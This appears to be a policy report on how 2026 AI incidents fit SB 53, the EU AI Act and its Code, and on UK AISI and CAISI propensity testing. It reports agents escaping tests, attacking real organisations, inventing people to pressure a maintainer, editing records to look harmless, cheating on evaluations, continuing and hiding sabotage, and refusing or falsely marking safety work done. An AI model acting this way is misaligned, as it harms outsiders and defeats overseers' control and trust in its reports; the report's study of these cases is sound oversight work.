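A Signatory must also update its Model Report if a near miss materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. The near miss can involve "a similar model", meaning one that the Signatory assumes to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, so a developer might have to reconsider its own model because of what a competitor's model did. The Signatory should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and then has five business days to give it to the AI Office.

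### UK AISI's hacking test

Several incidents in 2026 show how these definitions work. In late July, UK AISI was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To measure the models' full ability, it had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

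In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

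UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It attributed the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence in pursuing the task. The instructions in some runs also wrongly led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This only partly explains the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet connection, and the evaluation had no live monitoring system.

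Going by these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth. That rate is not a usable estimate of its propensity in ordinary work, because the task was a hacking exercise, the filters were off, and agents built on each other's work, so the runs were not fully independent. UK AISI also could not be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. Still, an external evaluator found this behaviour during a capability test, which is some evidence that such tests can reveal propensities nobody set out to measure.

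### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July, a week before UK AISI's discovery, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards at the time. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as a more capable, unreleased model.

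According to The Record, Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. A second technology company, Modal Labs, said OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems too, Fortune (2026) reported. The day before the disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

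OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its released products would have identified the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. This gives some reassurance about customers' use of the models, but less about internal testing, where developers often remove those guardrails on purpose.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic reported three incidents of its own on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

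All four incidents happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Ignored strong evidence that the systems were real |
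| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | Checked whether they were real but misread the evidence |
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target; copied user data and deleted records | Knew the company was real but did not check that the attack was authorised |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Apparently no worse than the others; not yet studied in the same depth |

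At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation. In its alignment assessment, Anthropic describes rerunning the Mythos 5 incident from various points with the evidence altered. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, favouring interpretations that let them continue. It found no sign of goals beyond the task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight.

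This change of mind shows why follow-up reports matter. A developer that must report within a few days will often have little evidence except the model's own explanation of its behaviour. The Code requires updates and a final report, so the AI Office should receive the corrected explanation. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

Anthropic has also voluntarily given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. Neither SB 53 nor Commitment 9 requires outside investigators after an incident.

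### Did SB 53 require a report?

SB 53 puts the duty to report on the model's developer, so UK AISI did not have to report on its test. Any report would have had to come from Anthropic or OpenAI.

| Element of SB 53 | UK AISI's test | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ training operations | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain; may differ between models |
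| Unauthorised access to weights, with injury | No injury reported | No injury reported | No injury reported |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below the threshold | Far below the threshold, on the reported damage | Far below the threshold, on the reported damage |
| Loss of control, with injury | Control arguable; no injury reported | Control probably lost; no injury reported | Control arguable; no injury reported |
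| Deceptive techniques | Yes | Uncertain | Probably not |
| Used against the developer's controls or monitoring | Probably not | Controls, yes | Probably not |
| Outside a test designed to elicit this | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |

The first row alone could determine whether a report is required, because SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but does not require them to.

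If the models are above the threshold, only the fourth kind of incident is a realistic possibility. In UK AISI's test, an agent plainly used deception, but against a software maintainer and other members of the public. The network controls and monitoring around the test belonged to UK AISI, not Anthropic. A court would have to read the words "against the frontier developer" very broadly to cover this.

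The Hugging Face incident has almost the opposite problem. The models got past OpenAI's own controls, but breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deceptive. The case for a report would be much stronger if the models disguised their activity to avoid detection by OpenAI's staff or monitoring software.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident is a closer call than the company's overall conclusion suggests. When Anthropic later tested new monitoring software on the transcript, the software missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. But SB 53 requires deception used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which seems to require some kind of purpose. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, and the new software was not in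 use at the time of the incident.

Anthropic's findings support both sides of the question of whether catastrophic risk increased. It wrote that its pre-release audits had given no indication of misalignment this severe, but that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment.

On the published facts, developers probably did not have to report any of these incidents in California, though this is least certain for the Hugging Face incident. The public cannot check with the state whether anyone filed a report anyway, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. A count of zero in the first publication would be informative, but if the count were two or three, readers might still be unable to tell which incidents were included.

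It is also unclear what a report would lead to. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but might hear nothing more after promptly reporting a dangerous propensity.

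### Did the Code require a report?

The Code fits these incidents much better, mainly because it covers cyberattacks without requiring death or injury and does not exclude tests. Signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which, read literally, includes development.

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** This is the clearest case, because the Code counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches and the models reached real internal data and credentials. OpenAI therefore had five days to report the incident after learning that its models were involved. It seems to have notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to an earlier report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This suggests OpenAI either thought the duty applied or preferred not to argue about it.

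Of Anthropic's four models, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 were probably subject to the five-day deadline, because both got into real organisations' systems. Opus 4.7 also copied user data, which could infringe fundamental-rights law if it affected people in the EU, but the 15-day deadline for that would come later. Being an early version doesn't in itself exempt the early Opus 4.6 from the Code, because the Code treats different versions as the same model for most purposes. Its incident happened in January, but the deadline would run from August, when Anthropic learned of it. The internal research model is the most doubtful case, because the Act regulates models on the EU market and Anthropic may never have put this one there.

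Most of the behaviour in UK AISI's test looks like a near miss. The five-day deadline applies when a model's involvement "led to" a serious breach, and the most serious attack failed because a person refused the code. UK AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases. If Mythos 5 is on the EU market, Anthropic would then have to consider whether its Model Report for the model was still sound. Anthropic could hardly leave the report unchanged after acknowledging that its audits missed misalignment this severe.

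One legal difficulty affects all three. Where the AI Act defines a term, its definition overrides the Code's. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by four types of harm: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches are not on the list, so a Signatory could argue that a breach causing none of these harms is not a serious incident, whatever deadline the Code sets. The drafters probably didn't intend this reading, because it would give the Code's express mention of cyberattacks and self-exfiltration much less effect, but the AI Office has good reason to clarify the point.

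### The Commission's questions

In August, the AI Office sent requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. External evaluation was therefore among the first subjects the AI Office pursued with its new powers.

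In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. The Commission wanted more detail about what had happened and whether the models had hit any organisations based in the EU.

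Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission had only requested information, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was still assessing the replies.

Timing may complicate any investigation, because the Hugging Face breach and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July all happened before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. However, Soares (2026) points out that the developers' duties had applied since the previous year.

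### Does the AI Act cover research?

The more fundamental dispute is whether the AI Act covers these tests at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on AI models before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that, under this exemption, the Commission has no authority over the incidents because they happened during testing.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) gives this view some support because it requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. A duty to manage risks from development would achieve little if the exemption put all development outside the law's scope.

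The exemption also covers only activity before a model goes on the market. OpenAI can therefore rely on it more easily for its unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, if Sol was already on the EU market at the time of the test. Both models were involved in the same incident, so it may be hard to separate what each did.

Finally, Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The models acted in the real world, but OpenAI and Anthropic had intended to test them in closed environments, so the Commission would have to argue that the actual conditions count rather than the intended ones. UK AISI deliberately opened the internet connection in its test, but it is a foreign government body, not the models' developer.

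A 2025 paper, *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, warns researchers more generally that the Act's exceptions do not cover all research and that the Act can apply to work done outside the EU. This is consistent with the Commission's position but does not confirm it.

The Commission's case seems stronger for models already on the market, and weak for a model the company never intended to release. If the lawyers are right, a developer that saw its unreleased model attack outsiders during a test would have no duty to tell the AI Office at the time. The duty would arise later, if the company decided to sell the model in the EU, because its assessment and Model Report would then have to take the incident into account.

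## How the UK AI Security Institute tests whether models misbehave

UK AISI cannot require developers to hand over documents or models, but it has published some of the most detailed third-party evidence on how named models behave when they have a choice. It calls its propensity tests "alignment evaluations".

UK AISI began by testing capabilities. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered chemical, biological, cyber and agent capabilities and the strength of developers' safeguards. In November 2025, it published alignment results for three Claude models on its blog. Since then, some of its most striking propensity evidence has come from capability tests in which models broke the rules.

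### Access depends on goodwill

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill. It has made voluntary arrangements with several of them. By September 2025 it was collaborating with Anthropic and OpenAI. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind that December and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. UK AISI's summary of the Microsoft partnership lists high-risk capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI, but not propensities.

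Developers decide how much access to give UK AISI for each test, so access varies, though it has clearly grown. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes the 2025 collaborations as giving evaluators deep access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. Even so, when UK AISI first tested for sabotage, it could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. In July 2026 it could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning but still lacked full access for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. By September OpenAI was providing GPT-6 Astra's raw reasoning and letting UK AISI run the model without its filters against cyber misuse.

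UK AISI designs its own tests and chooses which models to request. In its first year, it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, as it explained in 2024. A developer can still prevent a test of an unreleased model by withholding it.

In early 2024, UK AISI planned to keep its detailed results and methods private so that nobody could manipulate the tests, according to the trade association techUK (2024). UK AISI now publishes long papers with sample scenarios. Developers may publish the results first. For example, OpenAI summarised UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model, 25 days before UK AISI published its own report.

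*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes restricted access to transcripts from the July 2026 hacking test in which agents attacked real people. A few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read the transcripts in full, and a larger group could read redacted versions.

UK AISI has published unfavourable findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company seems able to block all such findings. These publications are weaker evidence that UK AISI's need for access never affects what it tests or how it words the results. A government body that wants access to a company's next model has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a private evaluator that wants another contract.

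### A simulated AI company

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Developers already use models for this kind of work, and sabotage could leave them with later models that they cannot reliably direct.

The researchers built the test on Petri, an open-source tool in which one model simulates another model's environment. The simulating model writes the messages from human colleagues and makes up a plausible output whenever the tested model runs a command, so nothing the tested model does has any real effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the simulating model throughout, including when it was also the model under test.

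Ordinary Petri runs can look fake because the tools are suspiciously convenient or the users unrealistic. The researchers therefore simulated Anthropic staff using an internal version of the company's programming agent, Claude Code. They inspected the requests the real Claude Code sends and copied its tools and the way it manages long tasks.

Each scenario combines four choices:

| What varies | Examples |
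|---|---|
| Aim of the research | Reduce a model's self-preservation, or its tendency to report wrongdoing that has not happened; alternatively, an ordinary aim such as better mathematics |
| Task | Generate training data, summarise experiments, or choose a monitor for live traffic |
| Threat to the tested model | The research will change the tested model itself, or a different model |
| Autonomy | The model works alone, or helps a user step by step |

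For example, the tested model might work alone on training data meant to make it less self-preserving. It could sabotage the project by writing examples that teach the wrong lesson or none. The researchers can change one factor and keep the others the same to see whether a model behaves differently when, say, its own replacement is at stake.

A second model then grades each transcript, using notes on what good work, poor work and sabotage would look like in that scenario. People check the transcripts it flags. The simulating model can rewind a conversation and try another approach, often because the tested model has refused or suspected it was being tested. One run may have several branches with different endings. The researchers count results on the last branch, on any branch and as an average across branches.

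The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed sabotage. The grader flagged a few runs, but all the flagged transcripts that people reviewed were false alarms. In most of these, the model had a reasonable justification for doing something less than ideal.

The grader was also hard to tune because these tests produced no confirmed sabotage to check it against. It could have missed subtle sabotage, which nobody would then have reviewed. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught, or in response to a trigger they did not test.

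### Refusals instead of sabotage

The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the work. Sometimes they objected to its aim, arguing for example that self-preservation is valid in certain circumstances. They also objected to helping train themselves and to making broad changes to a live model without human approval. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

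The aim of the research had the largest effect on refusals. The two models refused safety-related work far more often than ordinary work, but a direct threat to the tested model made no overall difference. That counts against the simplest explanation, that the models were protecting themselves.

An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because the person who asked for the work knows it has not been done. It can still weaken human control if the refused task is to make a model easier to correct. Some refusals were less open. When working alone, the two models frequently used the tool to mark a task as finished without attempting it, though they sometimes did the work after two or three automated reminders.

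UK AISI's staff saw the same behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help reformat the text of these scenarios because the research involved deception. In another project, it helped only after a researcher wrote a document explaining why the work was important, and the pre-release version of Opus 4.5 refused even then. Such cases were rare, but they are useful evidence that the refusals in testing were not just a product of the simulation.

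### Could the models tell that it was a test?

Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in two ways. They first counted how often a model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this means little because the researchers could not read its reasoning.

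The researchers also asked models directly to tell simulated sessions from records of UK AISI staff working with Claude Code. When the simulation reproduced the same everyday tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at identifying the sabotage scenarios as tests, and their explanations often cited the sensitive, high-stakes nature of the work.

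The researchers had therefore largely fixed the unrealistic setting, but the task was still unusual. This may be partly unavoidable, because a company that really did ask a model to help change the model's own values would also be giving it an unusual task, and the model might suspect a test then too. If so, its behaviour in the simulation could still be a fair guide to how it would behave in practice.

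### Continuing sabotage that has already begun

UK AISI enlarged the study in April 2026. It tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in 297 scenarios where the model worked alone. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no unprompted sabotage by any of the four models. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 rarely refused to help.

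If each model went through each scenario only once, a sabotage rate of up to about 1% could still have gone unseen.

UK AISI added a second test that begins with sabotage already under way. Another model produces a realistic record of an agent reasoning about sabotage and carrying it out. The researchers cut this record off at various points and give it to the tested model as its own history. The tested model can then expose and correct the damage, or continue the sabotage.

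| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Hid it, among the relevant continued cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | Not applicable |

The last column covers cases where the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it. "Hid it" means the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview did this so much more often than the other models.

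These rates measure how often the models continue sabotage, not how often they would start it. A model may continue partly because the history makes sabotage look like the established plan. The test is still relevant to companies where several models work on the same project, since one model could take over a task that another had sabotaged. UK AISI thinks models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in untested situations, but says the relationship is unclear.

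All four models came from Anthropic, and all could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked. The results support the narrow conclusion that, in a fairly wide set of research tasks, these models did not sabotage the work on their own initiative, but most would sometimes go along with sabotage.

### Cheating in capability tests

UK AISI designed its hacking tests to measure hacking ability, not propensities. A model has to break into a simulated system to find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. The rules set out which systems it may attack. If a model breaks these rules to get the flag, its score may overstate its hacking ability, so UK AISI's staff read transcripts to catch such cases.

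AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach a goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. A monitoring model labelled whole runs and individual actions, and the researchers adjusted it several times to reduce false alarms.

The institute found cheating in all the cyber capability evaluations, and every model attempted it at least some of the time. The five models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop. GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the testing software for leaks or attacked systems other than the target, sometimes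 including the machine they were running on.

In a more serious case, UK AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into UK AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

More capable models did not consistently cheat more. UK AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, not just on its capabilities.

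Capability tests have some advantages as a source of propensity evidence. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but the tasks gave them a reason and an opportunity to do so. Testers already run these tasks many times, so finding rare behaviour takes less extra work. The tests also give a model fewer signs that its honesty is being checked, because their obvious purpose is to measure skill.

However, testers have to look for the cheating, because the models did not reliably admit to it when asked and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The models described it as wrong less than half the time. If a testing firm records only whether a model found the flag, it could report a high capability score and miss the most useful propensity evidence in the same transcripts.

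### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

A week after the cheating study came out, UK AISI discovered the July incident. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests and by October had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. It also turned the incident into a propensity test that could not harm anyone.

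*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target but also appeared to give the model internet access. Most began with the kind of summary that agents use to keep track of long tasks, describing earlier attempts that had all failed. In one published example, the summary covers more than 19 hours of failure, and the instructions tell the model not to give up if its first approach doesn't work.

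The test measured whether the model would attempt a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that the target uses. The attack had up to five stages:

1. researching an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source project
2. developing and testing the harmful code
3. creating a fake identity
4. trying to influence the person who reviews changes to the project
5. trying to deliver the harmful code

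Only the last three of the five stages affect anyone outside the challenge. The summaries did not suggest a supply-chain attack, and the researchers found no sign that the prompts encouraged one.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested in fewer scenarios. Astra sometimes made harmless contributions first to win a maintainer's trust, or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Some runs ended while a model was still trying to create an account, so longer tests might have produced higher rates.

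OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a lower figure, 60 of 499 runs (12%), from an earlier version of the test. UK AISI then made the simulation more realistic, partly by giving the simulating model more chances to correct its mistakes. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, and 29% is the better estimate for the finished test.

When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to Astra's instructions, its most serious attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This comparison used the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave in early tests. In the version that OpenAI reported, a similar change reduced the number from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. Much of the behaviour thus seems to depend on Astra assuming that it may do anything its instructions don't rule out, but not all of it does.

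Astra's requests for permission support the same conclusion. In the same ten scenarios, it asked for approval of a specific action in 82% of runs. The reply was always the same automated message telling it to use its best judgement and proceed. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this as permission, sometimes even after noting that the message was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking for approval is a good tendency, but it doesn't protect anyone if the model treats an automated reply as approval.

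The main doubt is whether Astra behaved this way because it had detected that the environment was fake. It correctly identified some flaws in the simulation and sometimes used them to justify an attack. It also invented flaws, such as when it miscounted a 64-character code as 63 characters and concluded that the code must be synthetic. Souly and colleagues think this awareness may explain some of the attacks, but they still count the attacks as failures because they broke the instructions whether or not the targets were real.

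OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra. In a simulation based on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to its programming agent, Codex, Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI also found no unprompted sabotage when it ran Astra through its safety-research scenarios. All these results can be correct because the tests cover different situations. A model may behave better in everyday programming but become less likely to give up on a task that appears impossible. UK AISI had also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. Still, a customer who read only OpenAI's comparison would not have learned about the tendency that UK AISI found.

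### Rerunning the incident with other models

Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the same evaluation on eight models, including Mythos 5, which had been responsible for most of the July incident.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
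| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult. Its score could rise with better tools or an easier target, even if its propensities stayed the same. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because about three quarters of its runs hit a limit on text length before they were due to end.

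The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 but also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. UK AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

The team also reran the incident, starting from Mythos 5's record just before it submitted harmful code to a real maintainer. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and a simulator produced everything that followed. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25.

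Mythos 5 gave much better answers when the researchers asked it about the situation. After about four edits, it usually said that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking when the task resumed. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although its size depended on how the question was worded. A propensity test consisting only of questions would therefore have missed much of the problem.

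The justifications were also often poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project as evidence that the target was staged, but many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude. It also sometimes treated the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues regard this as "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Anthropic had reached a similar view of its own incidents. Järviniemi's team suspects that training rewards this habit but lacks the information about Anthropic's training needed to check.

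### What the October statement asks of developers

On 12 October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the technical practices that AISI thinks frontier developers most urgently need. It followed the prime minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes it as technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate their models.

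UK AISI mainly argues that AI has progressed faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now arise while a model is still in development. A test just before release comes too late for some of these risks. The sabotage scenarios address this problem because they involve models working inside the company.

The statement does not require anyone to test a model's alignment or let outsiders test it. UK AISI writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort. It hopes the resulting practices could later inform formal technical standards, which regulators or customers might use.

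Its research papers give more specific advice. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model has written that it is in a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result from a simulation. They also want testers to use secure environments and live monitoring, so that a misaligned model cannot do harm even if it tries.

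### Gaps in voluntary testing

Every model in these studies came from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic made three of the four models in the first sabotage study and all four in the second. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have agreements with UK AISI, but the studies include none of their models, nor any from Meta, xAI or Chinese developers. Other developers' models misbehave too. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that models from Meta and Google have also been involved in incidents in which agents attacked real systems.

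Lack of permission cannot explain all the gaps, because anyone can download an open-weight model. UK AISI has measured the hacking ability of several Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K3 in a joint test with CAISI. It could presumably test the same models in its sabotage or supply-chain scenarios, and would see their full reasoning without having to ask the developers for access. Its stated focus on the most capable systems is a sensible use of limited staff, but a slightly weaker model that anyone can run without safeguards may be worth testing for propensity too.

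Developers that volunteer for testing also attract most of the bad publicity. Anthropic gave UK AISI unreleased models, full reasoning and incident transcripts, and UK AISI then published a table with an Anthropic model at the top. Companies that share nothing avoid this, so developers have some reason not to volunteer unless customers or governments treat the absence of such tests as a warning sign.

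A bad result has no automatic consequence either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day it published UK AISI's early findings. The decision may have been reasonable given OpenAI's filters and monitoring, but the company made it alone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says British law has gaps, including no independent verification of safety claims and no "power to stop".

### The case for working by consent

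UK AISI's original case for state testing, made in 2024, was partly that government testers can bring national security expertise that private evaluators lack. This argument is strong for tests on weapons and hacking but weaker for propensity tests. For those, secret intelligence probably adds little, and good access and realistic scenarios are harder to get.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's findings inform its day-to-day contact with companies, strengthen safeguards and help companies make release decisions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

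The evidence that this works for propensities is suggestive but not conclusive. In November 2025, UK AISI reported that two Claude models frequently refused, and by April 2026 the newest Claude models hardly ever did. Anthropic may have fixed the problem because of UK AISI's findings, or because its own staff and customers were tired of refusals.

Legal powers would secure access, but they would not guarantee accurate test results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that mandatory evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that recognises a test could still conceal what it can do. Such a model could also conceal what it tends to do. The paper rates UK AISI's accountability as adequate and finds the institute more transparent than any other voluntary regime.

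A legal right only to test models before release might give UK AISI less than it already gets from Anthropic and OpenAI, especially if companies resented the law and did the minimum it required. A right to see models' raw reasoning, test versions without filters and inspect records of internal use would be much more useful, particularly for developers that now provide none of these. The Commission's new rules for its own evaluations are closer to this broader right.

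## What US federal testing covers

CAISI, the US federal testing centre, also depends on developers' consent, but it has published far less than UK AISI about how models behave when they have a choice. Its evaluations mostly measure what models can do, and the few that measure behaviour test how Chinese models respond to attackers and harmful requests. The clearest federal statements about models misbehaving unprompted are in two voluntary documents from autumn 2026: guidance on incidents during training and testing, and an accord between President Trump and six companies.

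### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024 it worked with UK AISI to test two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The two institutes measured the models' biological and hacking skills and their ability to develop software and AI, and also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. Even under its original name, the US institute's best-known tests mainly measured capabilities.

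In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as CAISI. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) wrote that the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw more continuity and credited bipartisan support with preserving the institute's core mission. The change of name made little difference to propensity testing, because the institute had published hardly any propensity tests.

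NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the current mandate. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the administration's term for all AI. The centre evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses security weaknesses in adversaries' systems, including possible "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden response built into a model, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The mandate's wording closely follows the 2025 version, which was reproduced at the time by SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, so the second renaming changed little except the vocabulary.

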